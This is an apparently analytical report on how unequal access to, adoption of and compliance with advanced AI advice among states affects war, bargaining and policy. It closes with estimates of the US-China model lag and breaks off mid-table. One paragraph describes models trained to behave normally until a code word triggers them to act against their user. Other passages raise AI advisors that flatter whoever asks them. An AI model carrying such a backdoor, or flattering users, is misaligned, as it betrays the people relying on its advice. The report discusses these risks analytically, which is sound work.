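# Uneven access to advanced AI across states and its effect on outcomes

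## What it means for a government to have advanced AI, use it and follow its advice

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed skilled professionals in many kinds of intellectual work, and any more capable successors. States differ in which of these systems they can use, when, and on whose terms. They also differ in how much of their work they give to AI and in whether the people in charge act on its advice. Forecasts about AI and world politics often treat these differences as one, dividing countries into those that "have" AI and those that do not.

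Two governments can have access to the same AI and use it to very different extents. Officials in Saudi Arabia and France, for example, can query the same American models. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude AI* lists Saudi Arabia among the countries served by the company, which is American and makes the Claude models. Since 1 July 2026, Anthropic has also offered Fable 5, one of its most capable models, to public users worldwide, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), which surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries, gave Saudi Arabia the highest score, 66, and France the lowest, 42. Around two-thirds of the Saudi respondents reported using AI every day, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption* (2026).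 About 45% of the French respondents never use it at work, and 74% said it could do no part of their job, according to Min's *Which countries are the worst and best* (2026).

Of the five areas Public First scored, Saudi Arabia and France were closest on the supply of approved tools and technical support (55 against 42). They were much further apart on enthusiasm (79 against 46) and on whether staff feel they have permission to use AI (69 against 39). These scores should be read with caution, because Google sponsored the survey, it reached only about 300 people per country, and, according to Public First's *Methodology*, more than half of all respondents worked in local or regional government. Saudi officials also have some reason to sound enthusiastic, because their leaders have made AI a national priority. The survey did not test the quality of anyone's decisions, so heavy use does not prove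 better government. But even if the true gap were half as large, the availability of models would not explain it.

### Building, access, adoption and compliance

A state *builds* a model when an organisation on its territory and under its law trains it from scratch. *Access* is a government's practical ability to run or query an AI system, whoever built it. *Adoption* is the integration of an AI system into the work of a state's ministries, armed forces and economy. *Compliance* is the degree to which a state's rulers act on an AI system's advice.

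Most states have access to advanced AI without building it. A state can also be home to a leading developer and cut off some of its own offices from that developer's models. Part of the American government came close to this in 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, a label no American company had received before. By June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company was on a Pentagon blacklist at home while the Commerce Department was blocking its best models abroad. The ban was incomplete. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that Claude was supporting American military operations in Iran when the Pentagon imposed the label, and Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the National Security Agency with cyber operations.

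France has access to advanced AI but has not adopted much of it, at least in its public offices. Private use by staff does not fill the gap. Public First found that in workplaces that provide few tools, 64% of keen users log in through personal accounts and 70% use AI for work without their manager's knowledge. A ministry in that position cannot secure what its employees type in, check what comes out or plan its work around the result.

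Cases where a government uses AI but does not follow its advice are harder to observe, because governments announce the systems they install but rarely publish what they did with the advice. Among publicly known cases, the United Arab Emirates has gone furthest. In September 2026 its Cabinet approved a system of 32 AI advisors that analyse policies and draft laws, estimate their effects and make recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The approval does not show whether ministers follow the recommendations, and the government has reserved the right not to. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) reports that the Cabinet's secretary-general said in January 2026 that AI may inform decisions while authority stays with humans.

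Courts offer better records, though on a smaller scale and with much simpler software. Several American states give judges a formula that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that criminal court judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignore the official tool's recommendations, and argued that distrust of such tools does not explain this. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that Kentucky's pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the tool, but the actual change was smaller. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges did change their sentencing practice, but departed from the recommendations in systematic ways that suggest they were pursuing other goals. The tool did not detectably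 improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. Judges' circumstances differ from those of heads of government, and judges may well be right to overrule a formula, but these cases show that an institution can adopt an advisory tool, require its members to consult it, and see little change in outcomes.

Compliance is also easy to overcount, because a government would have made some of the decisions that match the advice anyway. Suppose a cabinet consults a model on 80 decisions in a year. In 60 of them, the model recommends what the ministers already meant to do. In the other 20 it recommends something else, and the ministers follow it five times. Their decisions match the advice in 65 of the 80 cases, or 81%, but the advice changed only five of them. Compliance is better measured on the 20 disagreements, where it is 25%.

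### Three routes to a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A government can query one on the developer's servers, download one and run it on domestic servers, or train its own. This choice largely determines who can later cut off the government's access.

Using advanced AI on the developer's servers requires the least of a government, which needs only a connection, a contract, and staff who can link the service to its own files and systems. The developer supplies the chips and electricity, but it can also refuse service. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks as reasons for barring the use of its services in certain regions. The developer's government can overrule both the developer and the user. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export control, a legal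 restriction on supplying a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals, to order Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer, Americans included, because it could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones. The European Union had secured an offer of Mythos only days before, after weeks of negotiation. The US government lifted the order in less than three weeks. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in the meantime, businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, and buying through a large cloud platform gave them no protection.

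Anyone with enough computing power can download and run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters, or weights, are published. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a very large one, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes how one user got it working on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips in two machines. For regular service, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to the hosting company Northflank. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters work out to between 1.3 and 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so 64 chips would draw roughly 100 kilowatts, a trivial load for a national grid. A whole government needs many such installations, plus security and backup. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic service for sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

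Skilled staff are scarcer than computing power. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes Thomson, a family of models for professional work that a team adapted from Alibaba's open Qwen models. The team had at most three dozen engineers and scientists and 368 Nvidia B200 chips, and *Project Greenhouse* says even that is out of reach for most organisations. Running a model takes fewer specialists than adapting one, but a government still needs staff who can tell whether the model works.

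Once a government holds a model's weights, no supplier can switch the model off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of the open models that OpenAI released in 2025, which American agencies can run on isolated classified networks without dealing with OpenAI. A supplier can still withhold the next model. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on advanced models. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds that include two trillion parameters, which Kimi K3 already exceeds. Use through Chinese companies' servers would stay exempt, so the rules would tend to push foreign users back towards the form of access that is easiest to cut off. The proposal was open for comment until mid-November, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a duty to register exports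 of the listed technologies took effect at once. Meanwhile, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without weights. A stored copy of an older model keeps working but becomes outdated, and running it requires chips whose sale another government may control.

**Training.** Woodward and Rogoyski, who rely partly on a consultancy's estimates, treat 100,000 chips as the standard size of a cluster for frontier development in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts, and the power and cooling equipment takes years to install. Research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a model, and few people have the skills. A state that trains its own model no longer depends on a foreign developer, but it still depends on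 its chip suppliers. Even the United States and China rely on foreign lithography machines and Taiwanese factories.

Cheaper training gives latecomers only limited help in catching up, because the leaders get the same savings and have also been spending more. Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or cut it by a factor of nearly three per year. But the cost of the leaders' largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. That growth may now be slowing as power, capital and data run short. Unless it stops, a state with a flat budget can build last year's model but will fall further behind the leaders each year.

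### What the best models can do, and who makes them

At the end of 2026 the best AI models match or exceed skilled professionals in many kinds of intellectual work. They increasingly work as agents, which plan and carry out long series of steps on a computer to reach a given goal, with little supervision. In computer security, for example, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published results in July from a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. By Woodward and Rogoyski's account, the strongest closed models, whose weights stay with their developers, completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten and Kimi K3 in one out of ten, with the American models' outer safeguards switched off for the test. These scores are already dated, since Moonshot had released a successor to Kimi K3 by November. American and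 Chinese companies make the leading models, and an April 2026 index cited by Woodward and Rogoyski found all fifty of the top-ranked ones in those two countries. The strongest American models are closed, while Chinese companies have led in open-weight models. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) puts the usual estimate of the open models' lag at six months to a year, and warns that theoretical physicists who had to rely on them alone would be at a disadvantage.

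### Who decides

A state has no single mind that hears advice and acts on it. Shorthand such as "the United States wants" or "France decided" therefore fails when describing whether a government follows an AI's advice, though it does little harm when describing access. The American dispute over Anthropic illustrates this. Within a few months, the Pentagon treated the company as a danger to national security, the National Security Agency reportedly worked with its engineers, and the Commerce Department treated its models as too valuable for foreigners to have, then reversed itself. In June 2026, the US government held several views of Anthropic's models at once, each backed by some official power.

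Compliance depends most on the *ruling group*, the people, including the leader, whose support or consent decides what a government does. This group rarely matches the list of office-holders. It can include party chiefs, generals, large donors or a royal family, and exclude ministers who have a title but little power. Its size varies widely between countries. In the Emirates, much of the group is in the cabinet. The prime minister and the ministers of defence, finance and the interior whom the Dubai Media Office names as present in September all come from two ruling families.

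The 32 AI advisors therefore report to people who have their own positions to protect. Such a group can accept a recommendation to speed up permits without losing anything. A recommendation to open the defence ministry to outsiders might serve the country just as well, but it would go to the man who stands to lose from it. Elected governments have similar conflicts of interest, over seats and party funds rather than inherited office.

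Two questions follow, and they need different evidence. The first is what happens to war, bargaining and dependence when some states can use advanced AI and others cannot, or can use it only as long as a foreign government allows. The second is what happens when a state has advanced AI and gets good advice from it, but its rulers do not follow that advice.

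## Scenarios in which every government adopts advanced AI at once

Some forecasts of AI and world politics leave out the differences between states in access, adoption and compliance. They assume that all governments adopt equally capable AI at about the same time, and usually also that rulers trust the AI and follow its advice. These forecasts predict fewer wars and fewer disastrous policies. Only some of the arguments for this still hold when access is unequal.

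### Three pictures of universal advice

Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, worries about an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that could begin once AI systems can design better AI systems. If one state seemed likely to gain a decisive advantage this way, its rivals would have a motive to sabotage or strike its AI projects first. Goldhaber thinks AI advice could prevent this if people trust the advisors, the advisors deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding out what is true, and different advisors share enough of those methods that one side can rely on the other's reasoning.

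In a scenario that Goldhaber calls Stable Game Theory, every government listens to AI advisors. Each government understands the current situation and the consequences of possible moves, and knows that its rivals are considering the same advice. The advisors also suggest hardware and institutions that would let each side verify a deal. Goldhaber presents this as a hope rather than a forecast and gives several reasons for doubt. Advisors might flatter their users, nobody may be able to check whether the advice is wise, and trustworthy advisors may take longer to build than merely clever ones.

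In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined how the COVID-19 pandemic would have gone with AI advisors that everyone trusted. Shulman puts the pandemic's damage at more than $10 trillion and thinks prevention would have been worth up to $100 billion a year, the average yearly loss if such a pandemic has a 1% chance of striking each year. In his scenario, officials in Wuhan ask what they should do in the interest of the whole country, and the advisors tell them to report the first cases and quarantine. Stopping travel out of the city in November or December 2019 might then have contained the virus, according to the organisation's summary, *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*. If the virus spread anyway, the advisors would tell the American president that the national health agency was blocking other laboratories' tests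 while its own tests did not work, and that much larger vaccine orders would repay their cost many times over.

In this scenario, the AI advisor changes officials' incentives as well as giving them better information. Shulman suggests that the Wuhan officials may have held back bad news to protect their careers. With the advisor, an official who follows advice that everyone accepts has an excuse if things go wrong, while one who ignores it looks negligent. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that an opposition party could ask its own advisor how to delay a vaccine until after an election. Shulman replied that most people would find this horrible, and that even 5% of voters could swing elections if they judged parties by honest assessments of their record.

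The replay also does not require every government to adopt AI at once. If China alone had had such an advisor and listened to it, every other country would have benefited.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time for war is the uncertain period before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can reason, learn and plan on its own across many fields. When a state cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack, it assumes the worst and arms, the rival does the same, and striking early begins to look safer than waiting. Kreps sees this pattern in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Getting through the uncertain period faster would therefore be safer, provided that governments could observe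 one another's progress.

AGI could reduce misunderstanding between governments. They could use it to simulate the economic effects of sanctions, or to estimate the chance that a proxy conflict would spread, and so learn how a rival might interpret a move before making it. Kreps imagines separate national and commercial platforms rather than a single system under the United Nations. These platforms would share rules for inputs, testing and the format of results, so that rivals' forecasts converge even if their intentions still differ.

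Much of this assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments can see one another's test results, computing power or similar signs of progress. Kreps concedes that a state may lose by opening up while its rival stays secret. China's proposed export controls and Alibaba's retreat from open weights have since made progress harder to observe. Kreps also estimates that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. In the same volume, Miles Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, and argues that racing leads companies to cut corners on safety. If Brundage's forecast is closer, the uncertain period will be short, but rivals will also have little time to agree on shared rules.

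### The argument in five premises

The three pictures differ in emphasis, but together they make one argument:

1. All governments get AI advisors of equal quality at the same time.
2. The advice is accurate and aimed at the country's interest.
3. Rulers believe it.
4. Rulers act on it.
5. Wars and policy failures come mainly from error.

If all five premises hold, wars and policy failures should become rare. Goldhaber's scenario for governments requires all five. Shulman's replay does not require equal access, and it departs somewhat from the premise about the country's interest, because the president's advisor explains how to win re-election. In that case the advice also served the country, since early vaccines would have helped both the public and the president's chances.

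Whether an AI's advice is accurate, and whether rulers believe it and act on it, depends on how good the models are and on what rulers stand to lose. The premises about equal access and about error concern relations between states, and they can fail even if every ruler has a faultless advisor and follows its advice.

### Equal advice at the same time

The American order of June and the lag of open-weight models show that the premise of equal access is false in 2026. Even if the gap closes as models spread, two governments with the same model may still get different advice from it. Brundage expects that, by default, other states will not be far behind the United States in models and will be limited mainly by computing power for adapting and running AI. In a crisis, a rich government might run ten thousand copies of a model on intercepted messages while a poor one runs fifty.

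A government that uses a rival's model also has to worry that the model was built to act against it. Developers can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular code word and then to act against its user. *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI* compares the problem to Windows, which Russian or Chinese security agencies can search for hidden flaws without ever being sure they have found them all. States might respond by building their own forecasting systems. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post that applies theories of war to AI, warns that rival national services could then hold on to conflicting evidence, much as the models behind pandemic policy became political.

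For some purposes, the argument does not require every government to have equally advanced AI. A general may need only a year-old model to learn that an invasion would fail. But when governments also use AI as a weapon, such as to find holes in a rival's computer networks, the defender needs to keep up with the best attacker, so the argument holds only if access is much closer to equal.

### How error can cause a war

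The claim that wars come mainly from error implies that a well-informed world would be mostly peaceful. The political scientist James Fearon set out the standard framework for testing such claims in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys lives and resources, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war ends in. Explaining war between rational states therefore requires showing why they failed to reach that agreement.

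Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to each of them. Each would accept a share of 40 or more instead of fighting, so any split that gives A between 40 and 60 is acceptable to both. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war, as shares of the prize, are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, both accept any share for A from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This assumes that the states can divide the prize and are not risk-seeking.

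If each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each values war at 70 − 10 = 60 and demands at least that much. The demands add up to 120, but the territory is worth only 100, so no split can satisfy both. If both were only slightly overconfident, each believing it had a 60% chance, an even split would still be just acceptable to both. No split is acceptable once the combined overconfidence is larger than the combined costs of war.

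| Beliefs about winning | A demands | B demands | Share for A that avoids war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side gives itself 50% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Each side gives itself 60% | 50 | 50 | 50 only |
| Each side gives itself 70% | 60 | 60 | none |
| Both sides give A 70% | 60 | 20 | 60 to 80 |

The last row illustrates the case for shared AI advice. If both governments accept an estimate that gives A a 70% chance, B lowers its demand to 20, and there is again a range of bargains both would accept. This holds even if the estimate is wrong. If the true odds were even, B would get a poor deal, but both sides would still prefer it to the war they expect.

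Fearon lists three reasons why two states might disagree about their chances in a war. Leaders may have emotional commitments, such as a belief that their own soldiers are braver. War is complicated, so analysts with the same facts may reach different conclusions. And each side may know things that the other does not. Good AI analysis could reduce the first two sources of disagreement if leaders accepted it. Fearon did not count these two as causes of war between fully rational states, because rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. But real governments are not fully rational, so reducing these disagreements could still help prevent war.

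### Why states would still hide information

Two equally good advisors will disagree if their governments give them different facts. Just before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. If Russia's near-certainty is taken as 90%, the two estimates add up to 140%, which leaves no possible bargain in the example above. According to Fearon, Japan had a far better intelligence service and knew how much its own army had improved. It had repeatedly offered compromises and might have gained by convincing the Russians of its strength. But the Russians had no reason to believe claims without proof, and revealing proof, such as the plan of attack, would have made the attack less likely to succeed. Equal AI advisors would not have changed this, because Japan's advisor would have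 had better information and Japan would still have had the same reasons to keep it secret.

States also hide how willing they are to fight, which can cause a war even when they agree about their relative strength. Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 100 and agree that each has an even chance of winning a war, but A does not know whether B's losses from fighting would be 10 or 30. B will concede up to 60 if its losses would be 10, and up to 80 if they would be 30. A can safely demand 60. If it demands 80 and B's losses would be only 10, B will fight, and the war is worth only 40 to A. When A thinks the higher losses are more likely than not, demanding 80 gives it more on average, so a rational A will risk war. B cannot prevent this by saying its losses would be low, because it would say the same if they would be high.

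Similarly, in July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders discounted such warnings, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Germany also concealed how strongly it backed Austria, because it did not want to look like the aggressor.

Better forecasting may even lead to more concealment. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, modelled two states that begin with no secrets and invest in military strength before they bargain. Each gains by keeping the other guessing about its exact strength, although this creates a risk of war. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* expects states to respond to AI forecasts with similar concealment, just as they may have turned to hacking and other hidden methods once satellites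 exposed what was on the ground. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that as AI agents improve, reasons to keep secrets will limit what they tell one another more than technical barriers will. A joint system that took in both sides' secrets and published only the odds might help in principle, but each side would have a reason to feed it misleading data and to suspect the other of tampering with it.

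The satellite record still gives the optimists some support. Early and Gartzke, who wrote *Spying from Space* (2021), report in an article for the Lowy Institute that between 1950 and 2010, states able to spy from space were less likely to suffer an attack in a major dispute. They attribute this to the difficulty of surprising a victim that can watch from above. So states did not manage to hide everything. But the finding concerns states that had satellites when most did not, so it is weak evidence of what happens when both sides of a dispute can see equally well.

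*Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models a crisis in which each side decides how long to hold out while the risk of disaster rises. It examines what happens when one or both sides learn more about their own stakes, meaning how much they would really gain by prevailing. When two equally placed sides both learn more, peace becomes more likely, because a side that discovers it has little to gain backs down early, and one concession ends the crisis. When only one of them learns slightly more, peace becomes more likely by half as much. But if the sides start out unequal, a small improvement in one side's knowledge can make peace less likely. Larger stakes also make both sides hold out longer, so AI that raised the value of winning could cancel the benefit of better information. The model contains no offers or compromises, which limits how far it applies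 to diplomacy. Even so, it suggests that equal access matters, and that good advice for only one side does not always help peace.

Shared knowledge would also not remove some causes of war. Fearon's other main cause is a commitment problem, in which a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain. Fearon set aside wars that benefit leaders while others suffer, though he called that mechanism very important in practice. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, so chance partly decides which disputes turn violent. Error and secrecy explain a good deal about the wars that began in 1904 and 1914. None of these works measures what share of all wars error and secrecy explain, so the word "mainly" in the premise remains a guess.

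### Similar models, similar mistakes

Goldhaber and Kreps both want advisors that reason alike, but such advisors may also make the same mistakes. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue (2025) imagines a diplomatic standoff in which several governments rely on models with similar designs and training data. The models all misread minor military drills as preparation for war and urge countermeasures. Officials who have grown used to good advice do not question these recommendations, and each government's countermeasures confirm the others' fears.

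There is some evidence that leading models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are perfectly correlated. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to a single forecaster with some noise. The study found no sign that the models' errors had spread to skilled human forecasters, but its test was too weak to rule this out. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

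The figure probably overstates the problem. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that a claim of too much agreement needs a baseline, which depends on how difficult the questions are. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would be right together or wrong together on 68% of the questions. If both fail on the hardest fifth, the figure is 100%, although neither has copied the other. Spiro's measure has a related weakness. When something surprising happens, everyone who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction, whether or not they think alike. The human range comes from separate research, so the comparison is loose.

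Kreps answers the objection more boldly, arguing that the sameness critics dislike in AI writing and art is an advantage in a crisis, because rivals who expect the same consequences can negotiate from a common starting point. In the bargaining example, she is right if both governments' models overrate the same army, since their estimates still agree and a bargain exists. But if the models share a tendency to flatter whoever is asking, each side hears that it has a 70% chance of winning, and there is no bargain. The misread drills are like the flattery case because each model exaggerates the danger to its own user. Kreps accepts that shared systems could compound flawed assumptions if governments treated their outputs as neutral truth.

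prue recommends that governments consult several different models and buy from more than one supplier. This need not make the advice worse. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier research which found that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about individual cases. Spiro's results suggest, however, that simply switching between leading companies adds little variety. There is also a tension between the two aims. A government that wants to catch its own mistakes needs models that disagree, while two governments trying to settle a dispute need estimates that match. They might manage both by using varied models at home to check any warning of an attack, and one agreed estimate at the negotiating table.

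### What would remain unequal

Even if every government had the same trusted advisor, states would still differ in size and strength. Suppose A is so much larger than B that it has a 90% chance of winning a war, and each side would again lose 10 by fighting. Fighting is then worth nothing to B, and the splits both would accept over war give A between 80 and 100. Agreement about the odds produces peace, but on terms that favor the stronger state. B may even do worse than before, because when A was unsure of B's resolve, it might have asked for less to avoid war.

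Weapons would matter as much as advice from AI. In the same volume as Kreps, Fearon argues that AGI will probably not allow either a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against nuclear attack. If so, even a state with a huge economic and conventional advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. A state without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would lack that protection, however good its AI advisor was.

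Richer governments could afford to follow more of their advisors' recommendations. If an advisor had told every health minister in 2020 to order ten times as much vaccine, only some could have paid for it. Data would be uneven too, since a state with satellites and a large intelligence service can give its advisor information that others cannot. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* adds that small powers may be less able to vary their behaviour to escape prediction, which would make them easier to attack.

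Institutions are perhaps the slowest to change. The contrast between French and Saudi public servants shows that sharing a model does little to reduce the differences between institutions. Two health ministries might receive the same warning about a new disease when one can test and trace contacts within days and the other has no laboratory to confirm the first case.

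## Scenarios in which one or two states lead, and how large a lead could become

Most published scenarios of AI and world politics assume that one or two states get ahead, usually the United States and China. How far ahead they get, and for how long, depends mainly on whether AI speeds up its own development and how easily others can copy it.

### What the main scenarios vary

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight scenarios written for RAND, an American research organisation, after interviews with 26 experts. Several actors develop AGI in four of the scenarios, and one actor leads in the other four. Each group includes one scenario in which the United States gains power, one in which its adversaries do, one in which both lose power, and one in which AGI development stops. The scenarios illustrate high-stakes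 futures, including unlikely ones, so the even split does not mean that the two groups are equally likely.

In the scenario "The New '90s", the United States dominates. AI is better at attack than defence, and the US government takes direct control of its development. Rivals are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in putting it to use. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China dominates, largely because it uses AI widely in business and society and offers surveillance technology and computing power abroad. Both outcomes therefore depend on adoption as well as on who has the best model.

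If several actors develop AGI and it stays expensive, the United States and China end up with roughly equal systems and a tense rivalry. RAND counts this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States loses its earlier lead. If AGI instead becomes cheap, companies, criminals and small states get it too, and both superpowers lose power. In the scenario that most favours the United States, a coalition of democracies stays ahead by denying chips to its rivals. Pavel and colleagues concede that even this lead might not bring a geopolitical advantage, since a state that follows quickly may get most of the benefits.

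*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), co-written by Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, describes eight possible "worlds". They combine two possible answers to each of three main questions: whether catching up is easy or hard, whether China races for the frontier, and whether progress leads to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or levels off for a long time.

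| | Catching up is hard | Catching up is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, China races | A race to reach and secure the frontier | Superintelligence spreads to many actors |
| Superintelligence, China holds back | The United States stands alone | The United States leads briefly |
| Progress levels off, China races | A long innovation race | A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| Progress levels off, China holds back | A comfortable American lead | AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G |

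A narrow lead could be decisive if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy. If copying is easy, Sullivan and Feldman think a state gains more from getting other countries to use its systems. They treat a permanent lead as an extreme case. Even where the United States stands alone, they expect China to start racing as soon as the Americans reach superintelligence. Their framework focuses on American strategy, and none of its eight worlds begins with China ahead and the United States following, although they do consider that China might win a race.

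Amadori and co-authors go further in a 2025 model. They argue that once AI has automated most AI research, the best AI will also improve the fastest, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Without international coordination, they expect the superpowers to race until one of three things happens: a state that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war, humans lose control of AI, or the leader keeps control and gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a superiority so great that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In their model, middle powers can do little to change the result. If progress levels off before AI automates research, they find the future much harder to predict, because access to AI no longer determines nearly everything else.

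The three endings depend on the superpowers failing to agree. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's own interest if the expected cost of losing control exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) also finds that shared risks such as misuse could create conditions for cooperation. But governments may disagree about how large these risks are, and an agreement may not hold. In one RAND scenario, the United States and China sign a treaty after an AI accident and then both quietly evade it.

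The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five scenarios that differ mainly in the speed of progress and in how concentrated development is. None of these scenario sets uses compliance, meaning whether a ruler follows an AI's advice, as a main variable. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on an expert workshop, comes closer, because it lists slow adoption and the displacement of human decision-making by AI as separate risks. But the second risk is that leaders hand over too many decisions, which is a different problem from ignoring good advice.

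### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The best Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to roughly match the best American ones, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail the frontier both rose and fell during 2026. In the spring, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. By July, the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, ranked third on the testing company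 Artificial Analysis's index when it came out that month (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*).

The gap then seems to have widened. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch AI estimate that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggested that the gap could reach nine months. The US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. American developers had also strengthened their defences against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in ways that hurt the Chinese models' scores somewhat, which accounts for part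 of the fall since July.

Other measures show almost no gap. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But on Artificial Analysis's index, the gap in November was 28%. These percentages depend heavily on how hard the test is, because two models that can both do most of an easy test get similar scores. A lag in months is easier to compare across tests, though it also depends on which tasks the testers choose.

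The lag also varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was clearly behind in computer security, software development and abstract reasoning, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. According to the same article, CAISI, which may have a political agenda, found a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis found a fairly steady one. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, according to CAISI. That was the best result for an open-weight model, but the leading American models did far better, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The lag in computer security probably matters more for a military rivalry than the lag in mathematics.

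A reasonable range for the overall lag at the end of 2026 is four to nine months. This range covers only released models, and developers in either country may have better unreleased ones.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China without being overtaken. On that view, a seven-month lead allows at most seven months of extra safety work. Qian doubts that China has a hidden advantage that would let it catch up suddenly. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into useful computing. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

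### How a lag in months becomes a gap in capability

A lag of a given length matters more when AI capability is growing faster. Suppose two states follow the same path, with one *L* months behind the other, and capability doubles every *D* months. The leader is then 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup> times as capable as the follower.

| Lag | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
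|---|---|---|---|---|
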